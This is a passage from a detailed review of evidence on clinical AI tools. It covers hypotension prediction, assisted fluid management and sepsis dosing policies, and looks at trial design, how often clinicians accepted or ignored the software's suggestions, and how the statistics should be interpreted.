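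Even with this accuracy, the index would produce many false alarms. Suppose hypotension follows 10 of every 100 readings. Based on the 15-minute figures, the index would flag about 9 of those 10, but also about 12 of the other 90, so fewer than half of its warnings would be followed by hypotension. A score of 85 doesn't necessarily mean an 85 per cent chance of hypotension, and an anaesthetist may be right to ignore some alerts.

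The main published criticism is that the developers selected their data in a way that made prediction look easier than it is. They counted a pressure below 65 mmHg as hypotension, one above 75 as its absence, and readings in between as neither. A reading of 70 can therefore appear among the examples that precede hypotension, since pressure passes through 70 as it falls to 60, but not among the examples without hypotension, which are all above 75. An algorithm trained on these data can do well by treating 70 as a sign that hypotension will follow, although many patients stay at 70 or recover without treatment. The score would then largely track current blood pressure, and an ordinary alarm set at about 75 mmHg might work about as well.

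Davies, Sessler and colleagues, a team that included Edwards employees, replied in 2024 with *Comparison of Differences in Cohort (Forwards) and Case Control (Backwards) Methodologic Approaches*. They took every reading in order, including those in the range the developers had left out, and checked what happened next. The index was about as accurate as in the original validation, but current mean arterial pressure predicted hypotension about as well. These results rebut the charge that the accuracy was an artefact of selection, but not the suggestion that a cheaper alarm could match it.

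### Trials that measured hypotension

Most of the trials measure hypotension as a time-weighted average, which combines how far the pressure falls below 65 mmHg with how long it stays there:

time-weighted average = (depth below 65 mmHg × minutes at that depth, added up) ÷ minutes of surgery

Lai and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for 128 minutes of a 538-minute operation. The shortfall below 65, added up over those minutes, came to 852.8 mmHg-minutes. Dividing by 538 minutes gives 1.59 mmHg, which is a bad case, as typical values are well below 1 mmHg.

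Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, reported the HYPE trial, which randomly assigned 68 patients at one Dutch hospital to the index with a treatment protocol or to standard care. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it, and patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes hypotensive instead of 32.7. Mathias (2020), in *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension*, notes that episodes of high blood pressure did not increase.

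The Taiwanese trial found an even larger difference in 60 patients having long operations. Lai and colleagues instructed staff to act within two minutes of an alert. In the comparison group, treatment began only when the pressure fell below 65. The median time below that level was 3 minutes with the index and 59 minutes without it.

Treatment times help to explain this result. With the index, the median time from alert to treatment was 43 seconds. In the comparison group, staff took 41 seconds to treat once the pressure was below 65 mmHg, but about 200 seconds from the point at which the silenced index would have alerted them. Both groups reacted about equally fast to the signal they had, but the index group got its signal earlier. The index group also had a higher median pressure during surgery, about 88 mmHg compared with 78. An alarm at 75 mmHg might have produced some or all of the same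 benefit, and this trial can't rule that out because staff in the comparison group had to wait until the pressure fell below 65.

Earlier treatment can also raise blood pressure too much. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a Greek trial of 99 patients, found that the index reduced hypotension but increased the time patients spent with high blood pressure. The investigators attributed this increase to probable overtreatment. Lai and colleagues, however, found no increase in severe high blood pressure.

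The Cleveland pilot had a different result. Its protocol, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, describes a trial at two centres in which every patient was connected to the monitor but only one group's clinicians could see the index. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 214 patients. The median time-weighted average was 0.14 mmHg in both groups, and clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts.

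| Trial | Patients | Median time-weighted hypotension with the index | Without the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPE (Netherlands) | 68 | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Cleveland pilot | 214 | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Lai and colleagues (Taiwan) | 60 | 0.02 mmHg | 0.37 mmHg |

The trials may have disagreed for a reason unrelated to ignored alerts. As the right-hand column shows, patients in Cleveland's comparison group had only about a third as much hypotension as those in the other two trials, so there was less for clinicians to prevent by using the index. Lai and colleagues suspect that Cleveland's anaesthetists treated patients more actively because a cloth covered the whole monitor. In Taiwan, staff could still see some of the monitor's readings.

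### How ignored alerts weaken a trial

An alert can change a patient's blood pressure only if somebody acts on it. If the alerts that clinicians act on are otherwise similar to the ones they ignore, then

average reduction = share of alerts acted on × reduction when someone acts

If acting on an alert halves hypotension and clinicians act on half of the alerts, hypotension falls by an average of 25 per cent across the whole group (0.5 × 50 per cent).

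The effect on the size of the trial is larger, because the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference the investigators want to detect. Lai and colleagues planned their trial assuming a time-weighted average of 0.40 mmHg under standard care, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If clinicians acted on every alert and halved that average, the difference would be 0.20 mmHg, and a trial would need about 80 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If they ignored half of the alerts, the difference would be 0.10 mmHg and the trial would need about 320 patients, four times as many. If they acted on only 30 per cent of alerts, it would need about 11 times the original 80.

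Low adherence is common in this field. *HPI Smart Alerts and Smart Trends to Improve Compliance* (2025) reports adherence of around 50 per cent in earlier trials that guided treatment with complex protocols based on blood flow. A trial may therefore be far too small if its planners assume that staff will follow the protocol.

However, ignored alerts can't reduce a real benefit to exactly zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the Cleveland pilot ran from −0.03 to 0.04 mmHg. The worked example's 25 per cent reduction, applied to Cleveland's 0.14 mmHg, would be 0.035 mmHg, at the edge of that range. The pilot therefore can't rule out that acting on an alert halves hypotension, but it provides no evidence for this either.

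### Why it is misleading to count only the alerts that clinicians acted on

In an extra analysis after the trial, Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues left out the ignored alerts and counted only the episodes in which clinicians intervened. They found less hypotension with the index. The investigators planning a follow-up to HYPE relied on this analysis. In their entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, they call poor compliance with the protocol the most likely cause of Cleveland's result.

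The analysis can't support that conclusion, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on. Suppose treatment has no effect. Half of the alerts precede slow falls in pressure that cause two minutes of hypotension, and the other half precede sudden falls that cause ten. Anaesthetists have time to respond only to the slow falls. The episodes they act on will average two minutes of hypotension, while all the episodes in the comparison group will average six, so treatment will appear to cut hypotension by two-thirds.

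If anaesthetists instead act only when a patient looks seriously unwell, the treated episodes will average ten minutes and the bias will make the treatment look harmful. Statistical adjustment for the patient's blood pressure and heart rate may reduce the bias, but it can't account for signs the anaesthetist saw but nobody recorded, such as blood collecting in the wound.

Random assignment made the two groups of patients comparable, and keeping all of their episodes in the analysis keeps them comparable. Investigators can then estimate the effect of acting on an alert by dividing the difference between the groups by the share of alerts acted on. This assumes that the alert affects patients only through the recorded treatment, which would be wrong if it also made anaesthetists watch the patient more closely. In Cleveland, where clinicians acted on half of the alerts, the median difference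 was zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

### Trials that measured harm to patients

Less time below 65 mmHg matters only if patients do better afterwards. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (2025), Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues tested for that benefit in 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. When the index passed 80, a protocol guided the anaesthetist towards a 250 ml fluid bolus, a vasopressor or an inotrope. Anaesthetists in the comparison group could use any monitoring they liked except the index.

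Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 per cent of patients with the index and 7.0 per cent without it. The risk ratio was 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so the true effect could be a large reduction or a large increase. Overall complications occurred in 31.9 per cent of the index group and 29.7 per cent of the other group. The median hospital stay was six days in both groups.

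The trial was too small to settle the question even if everyone had followed the protocol. With kidney injury at 7 per cent in the comparison group, a trial needs about 1,270 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. It needs about 5,900 for the same chance of detecting the 25 per cent reduction that would remain if anaesthetists ignored half of the alerts.

Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues also did not record blood pressure during surgery or measure how closely staff followed the protocol. Widespread neglect of the protocol is less likely because the hospitals had to have experience with the index and experts had audited some of their early cases. But no researcher was in the operating room during the trial, and without a record of pressures or treatments, nobody can tell whether the index changed patients' care.

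Edwards Lifesciences' *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, run at 11 US hospitals, also measured complications. Its registry entry lists the main outcome as moderate or severe complications related to poor blood flow within 30 days. The company, which sponsored the trial, ended it in December 2022, after about 13 months and 407 patients. The stated reason is "study specific protocol not followed during data collection".

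This sounds like anaesthetists ignoring alerts, but the wording is vague and could equally refer to research staff collecting the wrong data or enrolling patients incorrectly. SMART-BP is weak evidence about whether the index works, though it is good evidence that a hospital trial of this protocol is hard to run.

### Three explanations for finding no benefit

A trial of the index can fail to find a benefit because the prediction adds little to what anaesthetists already know, because the extra treatment doesn't help patients, or because anaesthetists don't act on the alerts. If the prediction adds little, a hospital should buy a simpler alarm or none. If the treatment doesn't help, patients won't benefit from better software or from staff following the alerts more often. Training staff or redesigning the alert makes sense only if the trial failed because anaesthetists didn't act.

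The Cleveland pilot's outcome was blood pressure itself, so its result doesn't depend on whether higher pressure protects the kidneys. The result could reflect weak prediction, ignored alerts or the small amount of hypotension in the comparison group. The Spanish trial is harder to interpret because any of the three explanations could explain its result, and so could chance.

HYPE and the Taiwanese trial show that an index combined with a protocol can reduce hypotension when staff respond. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average reduction of about 10 minutes per operation. But when only one group has both the warning and the protocol, as in HYPE, their effects can't be separated. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy*, a trial in chest surgery, comes closer to isolating the effect of the prediction because the comparison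 group also had treatment guided by measured blood flow. The index group still had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension. This is the best evidence among these trials that the warning itself helps, although it doesn't show that the index works better than an alarm at 75 mmHg.

Researchers don't need the index to study whether the treatment helps. In the PRETREAT trial, *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), anaesthetists set pressure goals according to each patient's risk of hypotension. Six months later the average disability score was 17.7 with these goals and 18.2 with standard care, a difference that could easily be chance, and none of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly. If preventing hypotension has a large effect on recovery, it is surprising that none of it appeared in this trial. PRETREAT doesn't rule out a benefit from the brief,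 targeted treatment that an alert might prompt, but it makes ignored alerts a less convincing explanation for the Spanish result.

A better trial would have three groups: the index, an ordinary alarm at 75 mmHg with the same treatment protocol, and usual care. Investigators would log every alert, every treatment and every deliberate decision to wait, along with the pressure afterwards. Comparing the two alarms would test whether prediction adds anything, and investigators could check in the log whether clinicians acted. Testing the effect on complications would still take several thousand patients.

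### Agreement with advice that nobody saw

*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, evaluated advice about blood pressure in a different way. It ran the records of 1,008 patients from six hospitals through a system called ZW-AA-001, which, unlike the index, proposes specific drug doses. It then compared the system's proposals with what the anaesthetists had done, and counted a match when the system proposed an intervention and the anaesthetist made one within the same five-minute window.

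The system and the anaesthetists agreed 73.3 per cent of the time overall, but this figure mostly reflects propofol, the drug that kept the patients unconscious. They agreed 91.1 per cent of the time on whether to change the propofol dose, but when both changed it, they agreed on the direction only 68.6 per cent of the time. In the other 1,717 cases, one would have raised the dose while the other lowered it. The 91.1 per cent figure counts these cases as agreement, although the difference would matter a great deal to a patient.

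For drugs that alter blood pressure or heart rate, agreement between the system and the anaesthetists was only 26.3 per cent, mostly because the system proposed treatment more often than they gave it. It proposed urapidil, which lowers blood pressure, in 452 of the 460 cases where anaesthetists gave the drug. But it also proposed urapidil 1,057 times when they gave none, so agreement on that drug was only 29.8 per cent. The system applied fixed limits, such as treating a systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) above 130 mmHg. An anaesthetist might accept 135 for a few minutes if the surgeon was about to finish a painful step.

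Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra proposals reflect a more proactive approach rather than a flaw in the system. At least one of them works for the system's developer. The study can't show whether they are right, because no independent expert judged which decisions were better and the researchers could not observe what would have happened to patients who received the additional drugs.

The anaesthetists never saw the proposals, so none of these figures measures how often they followed them. The 1,057 urapidil proposals can't be counted as refusals, and nobody knows how many of those doses the anaesthetists would have given if the system had been running in the operating room.

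## Fluid during surgery: which suggestions clinicians accept and why they decline the rest

Anaesthetists who use AFM see its proposals. In the nine-hospital study of the software, Maheshwari and colleagues recorded why anaesthetists declined many of these proposals, providing an unusually detailed account of clinicians' disagreements with treatment software.

### How the software arrives at a prompt

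AFM combines two predictions of how much a 500 ml bolus would raise the patient's stroke volume. The first comes from a population model, built on data from earlier patients, that relates the variation in stroke volume during ventilator breaths to the rise that fluid produces. For the second, the software selects from a log of this patient's previous boluses those given when the patient was in a similar state, and pools the responses.

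It also checks its past predictions against the responses it measured. If it has been overestimating this patient's response, it lowers the current prediction. The last step is a weighted average:

final prediction = w × prediction from the bolus log + (1 − w) × prediction from the population model

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the quality of the information in the log. A prompt appears if the final prediction exceeds the rise the anaesthetist chose at the start.

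Suppose the anaesthetist chose 15 per cent as the threshold for a prompt. The population model predicts a rise of 22 per cent, which the software corrects to 18 because the model has been overestimating. In the log, similar boluses earlier in the operation raised stroke volume by an average of 10 per cent. If the software weights the two figures equally, the result is 14 per cent and no prompt appears. If the log holds little useful information and its figure gets a weight of a quarter, the result is 16 per cent and the anaesthetist sees a prompt.

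According to Coeckelenbergh and colleagues, the software's inputs include stroke volume, blood pressure, heart rate and vascular resistance. Blood pressure can therefore affect the prediction, but the software has no target for it. The anaesthetist also enters whether the surgery is open, keyhole or done with the patient lying face down, because the last two can increase the variation in stroke volume.

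A bolus that fails to raise stroke volume makes another prompt less likely. A declined prompt adds nothing to the log, and the anaesthetist's reason for declining doesn't affect the next prediction. The same prompt can return after the five-minute pause if the patient's state hasn't changed.

### What happened to 2,550 prompts

Maheshwari and colleagues screened 1,017 patients and enrolled 330. The exclusion criteria included a body mass index of 35 or more, atrial fibrillation and serious valve disease. All the clinicians were new to the software, and those at each hospital could practise using it on two patients before the study began.

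The software issued 2,550 prompts, about eight per patient in operations that typically lasted nearly five hours. Clinicians declined 1,209 (47 per cent) and gave fluid after the other 1,341. They also gave 592 boluses without a prompt. They later excluded some boluses from the analysis, mostly because they had given a drug that affects blood vessels during the bolus or the patient's condition had changed abruptly.

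| Type of bolus | Given | Analysed | Raised stroke volume enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bolus, prompted because the software lacked information | 862 | 741 | 60% |
| Recommended bolus, prompted by a prediction | 479 | 424 | 66% |
| Clinician's own bolus, with no prompt | 592 | 508 | 41% |

The abstract gives the 66 per cent figure first, but the main outcome defined in the methods is the success rate for all prompted boluses, including test boluses, which works out at about 62 per cent (724 of 1,165).

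The 66 per cent of recommended boluses counted as successes includes many that raised stroke volume by less than 15 per cent, the usual setting. That setting is for a 500 ml bolus, and the software counts a smaller rise as enough for a smaller bolus. The median bolus was 200 ml, and half of the recommended boluses raised stroke volume by 11 per cent or less.

An independent committee judged that nine serious adverse events in six patients were possibly related to the software and that none were definitely related. Four patients had acute kidney injury, which resolved before discharge in three. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether these patients would have had the same problems under ordinary care.

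Edwards Lifesciences, which makes AFM, funded the study, including its planning, analysis and reporting. Three authors were consultants to the company. A fourth was a consultant during the study and took a paid position there in October 2020, before the paper appeared.

### Why anaesthetists declined

Clinicians could give more than one reason for declining a prompt, and they gave 1,451 in all. The table combines the study's 24 categories into broader groups.

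| Reason for declining | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure was normal (598) or high (34) | 632 | 44% |
| Fluid was unsuitable at this stage, or the operation was ending | 155 | 11% |
| Clinician preferred a vasopressor or similar drug, or was already managing the pressure | 120 | 8% |
| Clinician didn't expect a response, or recent fluid had produced none | 113 | 8% |
| Readings were doubtful, or someone was taking a blood sample | 107 | 7% |
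| Patient was already getting fluid, had just had some or was waiting for blood | 89 | 6% |
| The change looked temporary, for example after a change of position | 81 | 6% |
| Clinician was busy | 54 | 4% |
| Other, including six prompts declined by mistake | 99 | 7% |

Few of these reasons dispute the software's prediction. In about one in eight, clinicians doubted that the patient would respond or distrusted the readings or the prompt. The share rises to just under one in five if it includes changes that looked temporary. Most of the rest could be good reasons to decline even if the software was right that fluid would raise stroke volume.

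The most common reason for declining shows that the clinicians' aims differed from those built into the software. AFM's suggestions were meant to raise blood flow, while many anaesthetists treated a normal blood pressure as a sign that the patient didn't need fluid. Maheshwari and colleagues question that sign because a patient can lose up to 20 per cent of their blood volume before the pressure falls. Mean arterial pressure in the study averaged 83 mmHg, but about half of the patients received the vasopressor phenylephrine. In some of them, the drug may have kept the pressure normal while flow was still low.

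The refusals may still be right, because a patient who would respond to fluid may not need it. More accurate predictions wouldn't eliminate these refusals, but a hospital could reduce them by agreeing in advance on when blood flow matters more than blood pressure, or by showing the anaesthetist evidence of low flow alongside the prompt.

The 47 per cent also overstates how many separate disagreements there were. An anaesthetist who decides that the pressure is fine and holds that view for half an hour can decline six prompts because of that one judgement. One who gives the fluid may not see another prompt for some time, because the bolus has moved the patient towards the flat part of the curve. If an anaesthetist agrees with the software in one such situation and disagrees in another, the log could show one accepted prompt and six declined ones. The refusal rate would then be 86 per cent,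 even though the anaesthetist disagreed in only half of the situations.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the refusals partly to lack of trust in new software. Doubts about the prompt or its data make up only a small share of the reasons in their table, so the support for this explanation is limited. Distrust could still have influenced other refusals, because a clinician who has no confidence in a prompt may find it easier to write "normal blood pressure" than to explain that lack of confidence.

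### The missing outcomes of declined prompts

Because declined prompts have no measured response, the software's success rate over all its prompts is unknown, but the study's figures put limits on it:

overall success rate = (724 known successes + unknown successes among the other 1,385 prompts) ÷ 2,550

The 1,385 missing results are the 1,209 declined prompts, the 168 boluses that clinicians discarded and 8 more that the software couldn't analyse. The overall success rate is 28 per cent if none of these would have succeeded and 83 per cent if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the missing results.

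Neither extreme is likely. If the missing boluses had succeeded as often as the analysed ones, the overall rate would be 62 per cent. If they had succeeded as often as the clinicians' own boluses, at 41 per cent, it would be 51 per cent. The first assumption has some support, because clinicians most often declined because pressure was normal, and normal pressure is a poor guide to whether stroke volume would rise. But boluses prompted by a distorted signal would probably have succeeded less often, as would those given to patients who had just failed to respond to fluid.

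The investigators compared AFM with a 30 per cent benchmark from an earlier trial. AFM would match that benchmark if only 3 per cent of the missing boluses had worked, so it almost certainly passes. To match the clinicians' 41 per cent, about 23 per cent of the missing boluses would have had to work. That also seems likely, but it is an assumption about patients who never got the fluid.

The benchmark is also easy to beat. It comes from a protocol designed to maximise stroke volume, in which staff keep giving boluses until one fails to raise it. The protocol therefore includes failed boluses by design, whereas AFM is meant to stop prompting before the next bolus fails.

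These bounds are based on the simplification that every prompt is a separate chance to give fluid. If the anaesthetist had accepted the first of six repeated prompts, the other five might never have appeared. No experiment could measure a success rate for all 2,550 prompts, because giving fluid after the early ones would have changed the later ones. A hospital would find it more useful to know what happens to patients when anaesthetists routinely follow the prompts, which requires comparing groups of patients.

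### Whether the software chooses better moments than clinicians

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that boluses recommended by the software worked about 60 per cent more often than clinicians' own, a ratio of 66 to 41. They describe the comparison as exploratory, and there are several reasons not to conclude from it that the software outperformed clinicians.

The 66 per cent success rate for recommended boluses reflects both the software's prediction of a response and an anaesthetist's agreement to give the fluid. Clinicians mostly gave their own boluses when the software was showing no prompt, often presumably because it predicted too small a response. If AFM has any predictive ability, those boluses should succeed less often than average.

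The way the study assigned credit widens the gap further. Suppose an anaesthetist working alone would give ten boluses and six would succeed. With AFM switched on, a prompt appears just before five of those six, and the anaesthetist accepts each one. The software is credited with those five boluses and has a success rate of 100 per cent. The anaesthetist is credited with the other five, of which one works, and appears to have a success rate of 20 per cent instead of 60, even though the patient has received the same fluid. This would still show that the software could identify good moments to give a bolus, but not that it had improved the treatment.

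Clinicians also sometimes give fluid to stop stroke volume from falling, for example when a patient is bleeding. The study counted such a bolus as a failure even if it worked, because stroke volume hadn't risen. About 14 per cent of clinicians' own boluses were "other" fluids, a category that includes blood products, compared with 5 per cent of the prompted ones. This suggests that bleeding was a more common reason for the clinicians' own boluses.

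The strictest threshold for success, a 20 per cent rise, also applied to 22 per cent of the clinicians' boluses but only 3 per cent of the recommended ones. Maheshwari and colleagues report similar results at every threshold, so this difference probably explains only a little of the gap.

AFM proposes a test bolus when it doesn't have enough information for a prediction. Sixty per cent of test boluses succeeded, compared with 66 per cent of recommended ones, so much of the advantage over clinicians' own boluses appeared before the software had enough information to make a recommendation. This may be because patients are short of fluid early in an operation, when a test is most likely, or because the population model already helps to time the tests. Either way, the study offers only weak evidence that learning from the individual patient adds much.

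A randomised trial gives a better comparison because the clinicians' boluses and the software's go to different patients. *Decision Support Guided Fluid Challenges and Stroke Volume Response during High-Risk Surgery* reports a later analysis of such a trial, which assigned 44 patients to fluid guided by AFM and 42 to fluid at the clinician's discretion. Both groups received boluses of 250 ml over five minutes, and a rise of at least 10 per cent in stroke volume counted as a response. Across 448 boluses in 85 patients, the median response rate per patient was 50 per cent with AFM and 33 per cent without it, and the median rise in stroke volume was 12 per cent with AFM and 6 per cent without it.

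This comparison avoids the problem of credit, because no bolus that the control group's anaesthetists were about to give could be credited to a prompt. The advantage is 17 percentage points, down from 25, although the two studies defined a response differently. Anaesthetists using AFM probably waste less fluid on patients who won't respond. But the investigators compared only boluses that patients received, so the trial can't show whether the anaesthetists were right to decline a particular prompt. They also chose this comparison after the original trial, which makes it less convincing than a planned main result.

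### Whether anaesthetists follow more prompts with practice

Clinicians declined nearly half of all prompts in the nine-hospital study, but that rate can vary. *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* (Saugel, Critchley and colleagues, 2020) reviews an earlier study by Joosten's group in Belgium, in which 46 patients had major abdominal surgery with AFM. The investigators compared them with 38 earlier patients whose anaesthetists had followed a fluid protocol by hand. The aim was to keep the variation in stroke volume below 13 per cent, a sign that the heart wouldn't respond much to more fluid. AFM patients spent a median of 92 per cent of the operation below that threshold, compared with 76 per cent for the earlier patients.

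Maheshwari and colleagues describe compliance with the prompts in Joosten's study as high. Patients in that study spent 92 per cent of the time in range, compared with 73 per cent in Maheshwari's, where clinicians declined half the prompts. Maheshwari's limit was slightly stricter, at 12 per cent, and the patients were different. Even so, Maheshwari's patients spent about as much time in range as Joosten's patients without the software, as one would expect if AFM helps only when clinicians follow it.

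Joosten's AFM patients received less fluid than the earlier comparison group, with a median of 1,775 ml versus 2,350 ml, though other changes in practice between the two periods could explain some of the difference. Complication rates were similar. Joosten measured adherence as time in the target range rather than the number of prompts accepted, and a patient can reach that range without any prompt.

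In the French study *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, which used 100 ml boluses, the refusal rate was 20 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the nine-hospital AFM study. Most of the French refusals were for invalid signals, whereas doubtful readings and blood sampling together made up only 7 per cent of the reasons in the AFM study. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. The French anaesthetists checked a machine's decision against a short list of permitted objections, while AFM's users were free to decline as they saw fit. A 100 ml bolus is also a smaller commitment than one of 250 ml. The French investigators recommend that clinicians use such a system in 5 to 10 patients before relying on it. Each hospital in the AFM study had two practice patients.

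*Behind the learning curve*, a 2026 study of AFM in routine cancer surgery, covers 59 patients and 404 boluses at one hospital between February 2024 and March 2025. In the second of two consecutive periods, clinicians gave fewer boluses on their own initiative and more at AFM's suggestion, and the suggested boluses were more effective than in the first. The investigators interpret this as clinicians learning when to trust the software.

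Their interpretation is plausible, and the improvement in effectiveness is some reassurance against automation bias. If clinicians had accepted every prompt without thinking, the accepted boluses would probably not have worked better. However, the second period involved different patients, who may have been easier to predict. The investigators also analysed only boluses that patients received, so their figures exclude declined prompts. The share of boluses that came from AFM could have risen because clinicians accepted more prompts, or only because they gave fewer boluses on their own initiative. We would need the number of prompts shown in each period to know whether the refusal rate falls with experience.

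### Whether following the prompts helps patients

Raising stroke volume more reliably is worthwhile only if it leads to better recovery, and recent trials of related strategies are discouraging. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bauchchirurgie* (2026) reports that in the PELICAN trial, treatment guided by cardiac index (cardiac output adjusted for body size) was no more effective than routine care in major abdominal surgery. NIHR Southampton BRC's *Doctors warn against fluid therapy approach in surgery after global trial* (2024) describes a trial of another fluid strategy in almost 2,500 patients having major planned gut surgery in 11 countries. The strategy didn't reduce infections and increased the risk of abnormal heart rhythms, so the researchers advised against using it routinely.

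A national shortage of intravenous fluid in 2024 led one US health system to restrict its use during surgery. HealthDay's *Less Intraoperative Crystalloid Fluid Not Tied to Worse Surgical Outcomes* (2026) covers a comparison of 12,026 elective patients treated before the restriction and 26,950 treated afterwards. The later patients received about 75 per cent less crystalloid (salt-based fluid) during surgery, with no meaningful difference in low blood pressure or kidney injury, and readmissions fell. Most of these patients probably weren't as ill as those in the AFM studies, and other changes in care can affect a before-and-after comparison. The result still makes it harder to assume that an anaesthetist harms a patient by declining a bolus.

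None of these studies tested AFM. The PEFLA trial, whose protocol Coeckelenbergh and colleagues published in 2025, should do so most directly. Sixteen hospitals in France, Belgium, Canada and the United States began with their usual care and switched to AFM at randomly chosen times, in steps three months apart. This stepped-wedge design lets investigators compare AFM with usual care both within and between hospitals, although they must separate AFM's effect from any general improvement in surgery over the two years.

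The main outcome is death or a major complication within 30 days. The investigators expected this in 46.5 per cent of patients under usual care and designed the trial to detect a fall to 36 per cent. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry for *Assisted Fluid Management (AFM) System and Postoperative Outcome After High-risk Abdominal Surgery*, updated on 29 May 2026, gives 11 March 2026 as the completion date and 2,007 as the number of patients. No results appear to have been published. A smaller trial, listed by Tundra Space as *Fluid Optimization in Cancer Surgery With AI-Assisted Management*, was due to start in February 2026 with 176 patients, far too few to detect a similar reduction.

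PEFLA may also reduce the conflict between pressure and flow. Its registry entry specifies a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 70 mmHg in both groups, well below the average of 83 mmHg in the nine-hospital study, so anaesthetists should less often be prompted to give fluid when the pressure looks comfortably high. The anaesthetists also had a training session before their hospital switched to AFM.

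The outcomes listed in the protocol don't include how often anaesthetists accepted prompts, although the investigators plan to describe departures from the protocol. Without counts of the prompts shown and the boluses given in response, a finding of no benefit would be as hard to interpret as the result of the Spanish trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index.

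## Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis: whether doctors catch bad advice

An anaesthetist who gives a fluid bolus finds out within minutes whether stroke volume rose, but a doctor treating sepsis learns whether the patient survives only after days or weeks and dozens of further decisions. So when the doctor rejects a suggestion, it is hard to tell whether they have caught a mistake or turned down a better treatment.

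### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known software for this problem is the AI Clinician, a policy that Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. They trained it on data from 17,083 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, who rebuilt the policy from newer records for their own experiment, describe the method in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023).

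The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, each with a record of vital signs, laboratory results and the doses the patient received. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar readings, called "states". The developers sorted doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, giving 25 combinations. Survival earned a reward and death a penalty, so a treatment's value can range from −100 to 100.

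The software then calculates a value for each dose combination in each state. Roughly,

value of a dose = average value of the states patients reached next, assuming the best dose from then on

Suppose that patients in one state who got extra fluid moved to a state worth 60 half the time and to a state worth 20 the other half. Extra fluid is then worth 40. If patients who got more vasopressor instead reached the better state 70 per cent of the time, more vasopressor is worth 48, so the software suggests it. The software repeats the calculation for all the states until no change of dose would raise any state's value.

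The vasopressor's higher value is justified only if the patients who got it were otherwise like those who got fluid. If doctors tended to give it to patients who looked stronger in ways the readings didn't capture, some of the survival attributed to the drug would have happened anyway. Doctors also hardly ever tried some of the 18,750 pairings of a state with a dose combination.

The dose levels can look odd too. In the rebuilt version, the middle of the five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, because patients received little fluid in most four-hour steps. One clinician compared this to "sprinkling water on her". Estimates from past records suggest that more patients would survive if doctors followed the policy, although critics have questioned how reliable such estimates are.

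### Why sepsis has no agreed right dose

*Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional approach as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Doctors give fluid until it stops helping, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70 kg adult), and add a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. But a single pressure target doesn't seem to suit every patient, and specialists still disagree about how much to rely on fluid and how much on vasopressors.

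Too much fluid can harm patients, and Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) that vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. Nobody knows whether it is better to start vasopressors early or give fluid first. A patient with heart failure or injured kidneys may need treatments that those conditions make risky.

Researchers therefore have no set of correct answers to use in testing whether doctors catch bad advice. They have to either measure something else, such as how far doctors move from their usual doses, or decide for themselves which advice counts as bad.

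### How far a suggestion moves a prescription

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a screen. Each doctor worked through 16 of 24 cases. Depending on the case, the doctor had no help, saw what other doctors had prescribed, saw an AI suggestion, or saw the suggestion with a simple explanation that ranked the readings that had contributed most to it.

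Doctors who saw the plain AI suggestion prescribed doses that differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. The fluid difference adds up to 360 ml over four hours, more than a typical bolus during surgery. Seeing other doctors' doses produced somewhat smaller shifts, which could have been due to chance. The comparison doesn't show that doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the two sources recommended different doses.

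Explanations made almost no difference, shifting doses by 85 ml of fluid and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained suggestions, so asking doctors whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it affects them. Some commented that the readings listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers, because part of the appeal of such software is that it might find patterns doctors don't recognise.

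Doctors' prescriptions also became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than usual, but more varied when it was higher. A hospital that buys such software to make treatment more uniform could therefore end up with more variation.

The experiment shows that a bad suggestion could change what a patient receives. Nobody classified the suggestions as good or bad, so the results can't show whether doctors tell the good ones from the bad ones.

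### Negotiating with the software

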